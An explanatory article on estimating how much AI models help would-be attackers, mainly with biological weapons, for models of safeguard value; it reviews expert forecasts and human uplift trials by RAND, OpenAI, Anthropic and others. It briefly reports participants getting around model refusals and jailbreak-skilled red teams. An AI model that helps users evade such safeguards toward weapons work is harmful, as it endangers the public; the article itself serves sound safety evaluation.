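# Expert Predictions and Human Trials of AI Uplift: Choosing the Estimate for a Safeguard Model

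## What uplift means and where it enters a safeguard estimate

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the internet alone. AI developers and governments use the word mostly when asking about misuse, such as whether a chatbot would bring someone with little training closer to building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with such work, such as training it to refuse, running classifiers over requests and replies, and banning accounts. They take months to build and sometimes block legitimate users, so whether they are worth it depends on how much harm the model would add without them.

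The definition of uplift depends mostly on the comparison with the internet. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that testers should measure an AI's usefulness against the most easily accessible alternative, which is the internet. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They ask whether a model materially increases a non-expert's ability to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse relative to public tools alone. A model can outscore virologists on an exam and still add little if the person could have got just as far with a search engine.

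People use "uplift" more loosely than this suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, lists conflicting senses: some organisations mean any improvement in human performance, others mean only improvement in bad actors' performance, and OpenAI has applied the word to changes between model versions. Measured uplift can also be zero or negative, and the guidelines object that the word presupposes a gain. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running such studies. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, calls the term a misnomer for the same reason, since some studies find no gain.

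The internet also keeps changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now include AI, so people who are supposed to work without it may get help from it anyway. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers' risk thresholds compare a model with the online resources of a fixed past year, while others compare it with the public tools that exist now. The two comparisons can give different estimates of uplift for the same model.

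### Ratios and differences

Researchers report uplift in two forms. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, and the percentage-point difference is the first rate minus the second. Suppose 2% of people succeed at a hard task with the internet and 4% with AI, while the rates for an easier task are 20% and 40%. AI doubles the success rate on both tasks, so the risk ratio is 2 for each. But the difference is 2 percentage points for the hard task and 20 for the easier one. Over 1,000 attempts at each, AI would add 20 successes on the hard task and 200 on the easier one.

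Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewing medical trials, note that a risk ratio of 0.75 may describe a fall from 80% to 60% or one from 4% to 3%. Differences can mislead too. In another of their examples, an increase of 2 percentage points may be a trivial change from 58% to 60% or a tripling from 1% to 3%. Readers need the comparison group's success rate to interpret either figure. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a medical reporting guideline, therefore recommends giving both the ratio and the difference. Ratios tend to vary less across populations with different starting risks, but a ratio alone makes an effect on a rare outcome look larger than it is.

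Whether an analyst carries over the ratio or the difference from a trial can greatly change a safeguard estimate, because the people in a trial are never the attackers. Suppose volunteers succeeded 20% of the time with the internet and 40% with AI, and the analyst believes real attackers would succeed only 2% of the time with the internet. Carrying over the ratio gives attackers a 4% success rate with AI, an uplift of 2 points. Carrying over the difference gives them 22%, an uplift of 20 points. The two uplift estimates differ tenfold, and the analyst can't determine from the trial data which is right.

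### How a trial produces the number

The same person cannot attempt a task for the first time both with AI and without it, so a randomised trial compares two groups. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to a group that receives the AI or an internet-only group, which may search the web but not use AI models. With enough people, random assignment spreads skill, motivation and experience about evenly, so a gap in success too large to be explained by luck must come from the AI. Analysts normally compare the groups as assigned, including people in the AI group who barely used it, because dropping them would undo the balance between the groups. This comparison measures the effect of offering access to the AI, which may be smaller than the effect on someone who relies on it throughout.

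A trial usually records many outcomes, which raises the risk of a false positive. If the AI has no effect and a team tests twelve independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look like a real effect. To limit this risk, researchers can name one outcome in advance as the trial's main test, called the primary endpoint or primary outcome, but they do not always stick to it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main reporting guideline for medical trials, cites a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

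Some in the field dislike the emphasis on one test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring success at many points along a procedure, so that researchers learn how an AI changes what people do. A trial can do this and still rely on one test, as long as readers treat the primary endpoint as that test and the step-by-step results as leads to investigate.

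The difference measured in a trial also depends partly on chance. A confidence or credible interval gives the range of effect sizes that are plausible given the data. If each group in the invented tasks had 50 people, 10 would succeed on the easier task without AI and 20 with it, and the 95% interval around the 20-point difference would run from about 2 to 36 points. On the harder task, 1 would succeed without AI and 2 with it, and the interval around the 2-point difference would run from about −7 to +12 points. Researchers could accurately report "no significant effect" for the second trial, even though its data would be compatible with an uplift six times the measured one.

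Statistical power is the chance that a trial of a given size will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Reaching that level takes about 80 people per group when the true rates are 20% and 40%, but about 1,140 per group when they are 2% and 4%, although the risk ratio is 2 in both cases. Few AI trials are close to the larger figure. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110 participants in total, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Trials of the usual size can detect large gains on moderately hard tasks, but they would rarely detect small gains on tasks that almost nobody completes, which probably include the most destructive attacks. When an underpowered trial does detect an effect, it also tends to overestimate its size.

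### What expert elicitation supplies

Expert elicitation is an alternative to running a trial. Selected people answer numerical questions under a set procedure, and their answers are combined, often by taking the median. These people may be specialists in the subject or superforecasters, who are generalists with a documented record of accurate probability forecasts. Elicitation is faster than a trial, and it can estimate quantities that no experiment can measure, such as how many people will attempt an attack next year.

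The weakness of expert predictions is that they can rarely be checked against outcomes. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reviews the literature on forecasting terrorism and finds that past events are of little use in validating predictions of very rare ones. Righetti adds that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions from similar models. The ranges that experts attach to their estimates need care for the same reason. They look identical to the intervals from a trial, but a trial's interval depends on how many participants succeeded and failed, whereas a survey's interval records how unsure the respondents felt.

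### From uplift to the value of a safeguard

A safeguard model is a calculation that turns estimates of attempts, success rates, damage and safeguard strength into the risk that a safeguard removes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work one through. They multiply the expected number of attempts by the damage per success and the probability of success, and do so for a world without the AI, a world with the pre-mitigation model (the AI with its misuse safeguards switched off) and a world with the safeguarded one. Their full version makes success depend on the time an attacker invests, but the skeleton is simple. Subtracting the risk with safeguards from the risk without them gives:

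**Risk removed per year = attempts per year × damage per success × (success rate with the unsafeguarded AI − success rate with the safeguarded AI)**

Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage. They succeed 2% of the time with the internet alone, 4% with the unsafeguarded AI and 2.5% with the safeguarded one. The safeguard reduces expected damage by 10 × $100 million × 1.5%, or $15 million a year. A perfect safeguard would reduce it by $20 million, because attackers could still use the internet and succeed 2% of the time. The remaining $20 million of expected damage existed before the AI, and the safeguard can't prevent it.

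A safeguard on the AI can therefore remove at most the uplift. If it eliminates a given share of the uplift, its value is attempts × damage × that share × uplift, so an uplift estimate that is twice the true figure makes the safeguard look twice as valuable as it is. A high overall success rate among attackers does not by itself make the safeguard more valuable. If 90% of attackers would succeed with the internet and 91% with the AI, the danger is grave, but the safeguard can lower the success rate by at most one percentage point.

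The cap assumes that attackers who get nothing from the AI fall back on the internet and do no worse there. If they waste weeks on refused requests first, the safeguard removes slightly more risk than the cap. If they can turn to a different AI that raises their chance of success to 3%, the cap in the example falls from $20 million to $10 million. The identity also holds the number of attempts fixed, as Clymer and colleagues do. Righetti instead assumes that, in two of the three groups modelled, capable AI doubles the share of people who would try. If the AI raised attempts from ten to twelve in the example, it would add $28 million of risk instead of $20 million, and the cap would rise too.

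An error in attempts or damage carries through to the result just as directly. Uplift is more sensitive to error because it is the difference between two small numbers. If the 4% and the 2% could each be off by one point, the uplift could be anywhere from 0 to 4 points, and the cap anywhere from $0 to $40 million. An error in uplift also changes the fraction of total risk that a safeguard could remove (half in this example), whereas an error in attempts scales the risk with and without the AI equally and leaves that fraction the same. Padding every estimate for safety doesn't solve the problem. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations end up "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit.

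### Many estimates, few tests

Most of the numbers in such a model are expert judgements. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, surveyed experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the effort attackers will invest and how often they would succeed without AI. Experts also use capability tests to estimate the success rate with the pre-mitigation AI model. Only the strength of the safeguards is measured mainly by direct testing, in which the developer pays red teams to try to get past them.

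Righetti's model of epidemics caused by lone attackers has six parameters, and a trial of AI assistance in the laboratory would directly inform only one, the share of people technically able to do the work. Estimates of the other five have to come from historical cases, comparisons with other fields, surveys and interviews. In the main scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share from about 1% to 11% among science and engineering graduates, and the AI can also help draft attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. The estimated annual chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the second figure. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the analysis gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement provides some support, but they were responding to Righetti's work rather than starting afresh, and there is no outcome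 to check either set of numbers against.

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues stressed that a trial finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied. Trials also use students and professionals in place of real attackers, who do not volunteer. And trials are slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, observes that a rigorous one can take many weeks, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Yet when Active Site ran a large laboratory trial in 2025, the result surprised most of the specialists and superforecasters, according to METR. That is a good reason to distrust untested predictions of uplift, but it does not help estimate the parameters that trials cannot measure.

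An analyst choosing a number needs both expert predictions and human trials. The first step is to read the predictions closely enough to know what the experts were asked, and the next is to read the trials for what they measured and how precisely. Where a prediction and a trial concern the same quantity, the analyst can score one against the other. If they disagree, the analyst needs to find the cause before favoring either one, and it may lie in the people, the task, the AI model or the comparison group. The last step is to choose a source for each parameter and run the calculation.

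## Finding out what the experts were asked

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance that humans would cause a deadly epidemic. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of skill. Both figures depend on how many people try, how often they succeed and how far the disease spreads. A trial measures only how often participants succeed at a task, so the fivefold rise is not an estimate of the uplift a trial would measure.

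### The question behind 0.3% and 1.5%

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities, supposing that tests had shown the capability in the first quarter of 2026. The 1.5% is the specialists' median estimate for an AI that matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some of the other capabilities raised estimates by similar amounts.

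*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. It reports that 59% of the specialists had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The institute also invited superforecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and their answers were similar to the specialists'. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, in which the superforecasters gave lower estimates of biological risk than the experts did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, discusses using language models to simulate expert panels. It notes that human groups diverge so much that their answers are an uncertain standard for checking the models.

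The 0.3% that Williams and colleagues call a baseline is a forecast for 2028 with nothing assumed about AI, not an estimate for a world without AI. It therefore includes whatever chance the respondents gave to these capabilities arriving. Suppose a respondent thinks a capability has a 10% chance of arriving by early 2026, and puts the risk at 1.5% if it does and at 0.3% overall. The risk if it doesn't arrive must then be about 0.17%, so the capability multiplies the risk by nine, not five. Most experts expected the capabilities only between 2030 and 2040, so the correction is probably smaller for them.

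The rise also isn't necessarily an effect of the tested skill. If AI matches top virologists by early 2026, it has probably advanced quickly in other ways too. A respondent who reasons this way will raise the forecast mostly because of those other advances rather than AI's skill at answering virology questions.

The condition has been met, since OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, but that does not mean experts now put the risk at 1.5%. Later that year, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put almost the same question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked about an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and the median was again 0.3%. The panels differed, and some respondents may not have known of o3's result, so this is not a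 clean test of the earlier forecast. Still, an analyst who had raised the risk to 1.5% when o3 matched the top team would have been well above the estimate of a comparable panel.

Parry and colleagues define "human-caused" to include accidental releases, such as a laboratory leak, as well as attacks. A misuse safeguard does not prevent accidents in legitimate laboratories, so part of the 0.3% may remain however strong the safeguard is.

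### What the respondents thought safeguards would do

The survey also asked about mitigations. Respondents assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. In the 50% case, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% when respondents also assumed that frontier models had to stay proprietary and had safeguards against jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its refusals), and that major economies required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these medians, the measures together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 90%. They also brought the risk back close to its starting level in the 10% case.

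The 0.85 points are a direct expert estimate of what a safeguard model calculates, the risk removed per year. But the estimate covers the whole package, including the screening laws. Screening hinders people who never use an AI model, so it can lower the risk even where AI adds nothing. A developer that credited all 0.85 points to its own safeguards would also be counting the effect of those laws.

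### How far apart the answers were

A median of 0.3% can hide wide disagreement. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. The error bars in the Williams survey's published chart are 95% confidence intervals for the median, which show how much the median might move with a different sample of experts. They would narrow as the panel grew, even if the experts still disagreed just as much.

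Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the questions. Righetti, who drew on the survey's more detailed questions, found that respondents split into two clusters on whether a design for a pathogen that could cause an epidemic already exists. Some who were almost certain that one does cited past pandemic strains, which might not cause a pandemic today. Many respondents also seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures. Righetti gave these answers little weight. Righetti also suspected that some respondents had misread the question about how many people would attempt an attack, because their forecasts were so high.

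### A model that starts from a trial result

Righetti's own estimate goes in the opposite direction, from a hypothetical trial result to a risk. It covers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, which is narrower than the survey's question, but it counts any epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, a tenth of the survey's threshold. The AI in the main scenario has to pass two trials. In the laboratory trial, it must raise by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. In the planning trial, it must help graduates draft attack plans that a panel of judges gives an average score of 7 out of 9, which is labelled "satisfactory".

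The model multiplies six parameters:

- the number of people with the relevant training and enough money
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups of people. The arrows show what changes when the AI passes both trials.

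| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with training and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed operationally | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In every group, an attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and an epidemic kills about 2.5 million people. Righetti's summary table labels the operational row as the share "caught or stopped", although the numbers are success rates, and it has 33% where the main text has 26%.

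Without AI, 1% of the 20 million graduates could do the laboratory work and 26% of those would succeed operationally, which leaves 52,000 people. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, there is one attempt about every 640 years, and the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.03%. The biology PhDs are far fewer, but more skilled and more inclined to try, and they add 0.12%, while the remaining group adds 0.01%. The total is 0.16%, close to the 0.15% Righetti got from simulations over the full range of each parameter. With AI, the same calculation gives 1.1%, compared with Righetti's 1.0%.

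The graduates' rise from 1% to 11% is the only change in the table that comes straight from the laboratory trial. That change alone would raise the yearly risk to about 0.47%, accounting for roughly a third of the full increase. The rest comes from Righetti's judgements that such an AI would also double the PhDs' success rate, raise that of the least trained group tenfold and lead twice as many people outside the PhD group to try. The extra attempts by graduates add slightly more risk than the trial result. These judgements are plausible, since an attack that has become feasible may attract more people. But someone who cites 1.0% as the meaning of a ten-point trial result is relying mostly on Righetti's judgements.

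The planning trial helps decide whether the scenario applies, but it changes none of the numbers used to estimate the risk within it. Righetti expects AI advice to raise the operational success rate. But the people whom AI helps through the laboratory stage would be less able than those who get through unaided, which lowers the rate, and Righetti assumes that the two effects roughly cancel.

Of the elicited numbers, the 1% starting rate for graduates comes closest to the result of a trial's internet-only group. Righetti combined survey answers on how long attackers would persist and how often they would succeed if they did. The median respondent gave graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Weighted by persistence, these chances come to about 1%. People who keep going for at least six months account for 85% of the successes. Righetti also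 cites an assessment by 12 other experts, who put novices' chances between 0% and 5%.

A fixed-length trial measures one point on that curve, while the model's 1% is an average over people who give up at different times. Righetti estimates that only 32% of attackers who put in a month of work would last for three. Adding the full ten points from a three-month trial to the average therefore assumes that the AI also helps people who would have quit before the trial ended. That could happen if the AI speeds up the work or keeps people motivated, but the trial would not show it.

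### What the eleven reviewers add

Righetti recruited six experts, deliberately including people with different published views, and five superforecasters who had given high-quality answers in the earlier survey. The experts received $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400, for about five hours' work in March and April 2025. Participants read a draft of the analysis and gave a low and a high bound for each parameter. After seeing what the model implied, they gave final estimates, which could differ from the model's. They then saw a summary of each other's answers and could revise their own.

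The reviewers had read the draft, so they had far more information than survey respondents usually get, but they were also anchored to Righetti's figures. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. Among the experts alone, the median rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. For the same scenario, the risk rises sevenfold in Righetti's estimate, sixfold in the reviewers' and threefold in the experts'. The experts also expected the AI to add far fewer capable people than Righetti did. Their median rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti's estimate rose from 89,000 to 981,000.

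The 90% range around the reviewers' 0.6% runs from 0.1% to 3.3%. Righetti calculated it from the median of their low bounds and the median of their high bounds, so it describes how unsure a typical reviewer was, not how much the reviewers disagreed. In several cases, two reviewers' ranges for the same parameter did not overlap.

### Getting from risk to uplift

To compare an elicited risk with a trial, an analyst needs one more estimate: the share of the risk that comes from people like the trial's participants. Call this share *s*. If AI multiplies these people's success rate by *U* and changes nothing else, then:

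**Risk with AI ÷ risk without AI = 1 + s × (U − 1)**

Parry and colleagues collected forecasts from which *s* can be estimated. They asked their panel to imagine that the research group Active Site repeated its laboratory trial of AI assistance in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of participants succeeded with the internet and 25% with AI, the median forecast of the risk of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift then corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise in risk, which makes *s* about one third. If 50% succeeded with AI, the median was 1.3%, which makes *s* a little over a third, assuming the internet-only rate stays at 5%. On this reading, the forecasters attribute most of the risk to sources that do not depend on novices' laboratory skills, such as trained scientists, states and accidents.

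The fivefold rise in risk forecast in the Williams survey is compatible with very different uplifts, depending on the value of *s*. If all the risk came from people whom AI helps, the uplift would also be fivefold. If only a third did, it would be thirteenfold. In either case, the uplift would be smaller if AI also led more people to try, as Righetti assumes.

Skipping the conversion can also lead to double counting. A respondent's estimate of 1.5% already includes any effect of AI on the number of attempts. If an analyst enters the fivefold rise as a change in success rate and then increases the number of attempts because AI makes attacks more attractive, the analyst counts that effect twice.

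Another reason for caution about the link between trial results and risk is that the experts may have responded more to the percentage in the question than to the task it describes. In the Williams survey, the median risk was 1.25% if half of non-experts could make an influenza virus. In Parry and colleagues' survey, it was 1.3% if half of the participants completed the trial's core tasks, which are only some of the steps in making a virus. The second condition is easier to meet, so one would expect a lower risk. The two figures could also be close because most of the respondents thought that success at the tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to make influenza virus.

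The table shows what each study asked for.

| Source | Respondents | Quantity estimated | Assumption about AI | Median without → with the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 46 experts | Yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Matches the best virology team on a test | 0.3% → 1.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | 46 experts | Same | Enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.3% → 1.25% (0.4% with mitigations) |
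| Righetti | The author | Yearly risk of a lone-attacker epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | Passes the laboratory and planning trials | 0.15% → 1.0% |
| Righetti | 11 reviewers | Same | Same | 0.1% → 0.6% |
| Parry and colleagues | 77 experts and superforecasters | Risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Raises success in a repeated trial from 5% to 25% | 0.3% → 0.7% |

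All five rows are estimates of societal risk, not predictions of what a trial will find. The last three are based on an assumed trial result for AI, so an analyst with a real trial can see which forecast applies to it.

Surveys about AI progress in general are even further from measuring uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The ratio is again five. But the forecast covers every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, and both scenarios include AI, so no misuse safeguard could remove the difference.

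Some studies do ask experts to estimate uplift itself. In cyber risk, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate how a model of a given ability would change each parameter of an attack. Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, Parry and colleagues' panel predicted the success rates of both the AI group and the internet-only group, so the trial could test the panel's forecast.

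## Reading trials that score written plans and test answers

In a planning trial, participants write a plan or answer questions, and experts or an answer key score the result. Nobody carries out the plan, so these trials are safer than laboratory work. Most published human studies of biological uplift are planning trials. Their results range from slightly lower scores with AI to scores more than twice as high. The AI models improved a great deal over the period of these trials, but the trials also differed in who took part, whether the AI refused questions and how graders scored the responses.

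### Two trials with early models

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, teams of three people played attackers planning a biological attack. The main comparison had twelve teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two had the internet and a different AI model each. The report does not name the models, which dated from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

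Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with AI averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

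The result is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. The published scores imply a 95% interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the difference. With so few plans and such varied scores, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gain from the AI only if that gain was about 1.4 points or more. The data are evidence against a gain of one point or more, but they are compatible with a smaller one.

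A team's membership seemed to affect its score more than access to AI did. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual backgrounds, all with access to an AI model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around AI refusals, scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. Mouton and colleagues attributed this team's biology score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature, and reported that it made little use of the AI for the central parts of its plan.

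The AI models also had their safeguards on. One of them refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary web searches. The trial therefore measured uplift from a safeguarded AI, but a safeguard model also requires an estimate of uplift from the pre-mitigation model. An analyst who used RAND's result for both would conclude that there was no uplift for safeguards to remove, even though the safeguards may be part of the reason for that result.

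OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), released in the same month, reports a trial on a similar question. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and typically finished in about three hours. An outside expert scored the answers against a rubric without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the scores.

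On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not make participants faster or their answers more innovative. OpenAI described the overall result as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

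The experts' larger gain could be due to their expertise, the missing safeguards, or both. They used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent time trying to get around its refusals. Only the experts' gain of 0.88 points is an estimate for a pre-mitigation model.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI's finding of no significant difference depends on how it corrected for multiple tests. It compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, among both experts and students, 50 comparisons in all. To limit false positives, it applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. If it corrected for all 50, each comparison had to reach 0.1%. With 25 people per group, that requires a gap of nearly one standard deviation (a measure of how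 much individual scores vary), about twice the gap needed without the correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake because it suits a search through many unrelated outcomes with no clear hypothesis, while this trial had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test. Marcus also noted that on all five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. For comparison, the chance of five coin flips all landing heads is 1 in 32.

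Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural main test. If OpenAI had named it as the primary endpoint in advance, no correction would have been necessary. But a critic who picks the test after seeing the results can choose one that favors their argument, which is the problem the correction is meant to offset. The coin-flip argument is also too strong, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include more capable people, it would tend to lead on every task.

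OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It warns that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false positives, while a false negative may do far more harm in a test for dangerous capabilities. It also interprets the results as a sign that GPT-4 without refusals may help experts find information about biological threats. Walsh (2024), reviewing both trials in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought neither should be considered conclusive and that the same differences could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

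The dispute over statistical significance matters less than it seems when choosing an uplift estimate. The measured gain among experts is 0.88 points whether or not it passes a significance test, and replacing it with zero would discard information. It is harder to translate 0.88 points on a rubric into a change in an attacker's chance of success.

### Larger gains with newer models

Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies includes several Anthropic trials, whose results changed as models improved. In 2024, a trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift from Claude 3. In 2025, novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with 8 to 10 participants in each condition. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

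Anthropic later recruited participants with doctorates. It reported a ratio of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a virology task. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants, average scores were 0.64 with the AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, and the ratio was 1.73. No answer in that trial was a fully workable plan.

The ratios of 2.53, 1.97 and 1.73 do not show that uplift is shrinking, because the tasks and participants changed and experts tend to score higher without AI. The maximum score also limits the ratio, and this limit falls as people get better at the task without AI. If an internet-only group averages 0.37 out of 1, the ratio can be at most 2.7, even if every AI user gets full marks. A ratio of 2.53 is possible only if the internet-only group averaged less than 40% of the maximum.

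Small groups also make such ratios unstable. Suppose eight people with only the internet average 30 out of 100 and eight who also have AI average 75, a ratio of 2.5. If one person in the first group had scored 40 points higher, that group's average would be 35 and the ratio would be 2.1.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured correct answers instead of plan quality. The study, by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices questions and coding tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The internet-only group had to avoid the AI summaries in search results.

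The abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, meaning that AI multiplied the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the risk ratio is about 3.4 and the difference about 12 percentage points. The two ratios are close when success is rare, but if novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have taken them only to 81%, a risk ratio of 1.6. Anyone who enters 4.16 in a safeguard model as a multiplier of success rates will overstate the uplift, and the error grows with the starting rate.

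On the Virology Capabilities Test, which the forecasters in the Williams survey also considered, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. On both tests, novices with AI beat experts who could use the internet but not AI. But that comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30.

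AI access showed no benefit on one long virology task. The internet-only group averaged 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, a difference small enough to be chance. All participants had received a published paper central to the task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that they therefore mostly had to read rather than search for information. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source, and an attacker who already has the source would gain less from AI.

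The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, novices with AI scored 25%, experts 33% and the best model alone 49%. Most of the novices tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Copying the best model's answers would have nearly doubled the average AI user's score. A future attacker may have learned when to trust the AI, so their uplift could be higher than the trials measured. On one broad set of very hard exam questions, though, novices with AI beat every model working alone.

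In the study, ten people without science backgrounds answered nearly all the shorter questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so the results on six of the eight sets depend on a small group. The finding that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with safeguards is inferred from their written comments. An AI system coded the comments, and 10.4% of participants mentioned such difficulty at least once, but some of the others may have had trouble and not written about it.

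RAND's publications changed too. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their argument does not contradict RAND's trial, which tested older models. Evidence that a model can give useful guidance also does not establish how much further a person would get with it than with the internet alone.

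### A rule for calling uplift material

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial with a pre-release model. The trial, published in July 2026, had 527 participants and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had typically taken at least one college course in a relevant subject but had no degree in it. They wrote attack plans for a fictional attacker with a fixed budget, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

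The trial had three groups. The first wrote a plan with only a search engine on one day and revised it with AI on another. The second wrote a plan with only a search engine, and the third wrote one with AI from the start. Comparing the third group's plans with the plans the other two groups wrote without AI shows how much AI helps someone starting from scratch, which Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift. Comparing the first group's plans before and after revision gives what they call revisionist uplift.

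Some of the improvement in the revisionist comparison could have come from the extra time. People in the first group had four more hours to work on a plan they already knew, and no group revised its plan without AI.

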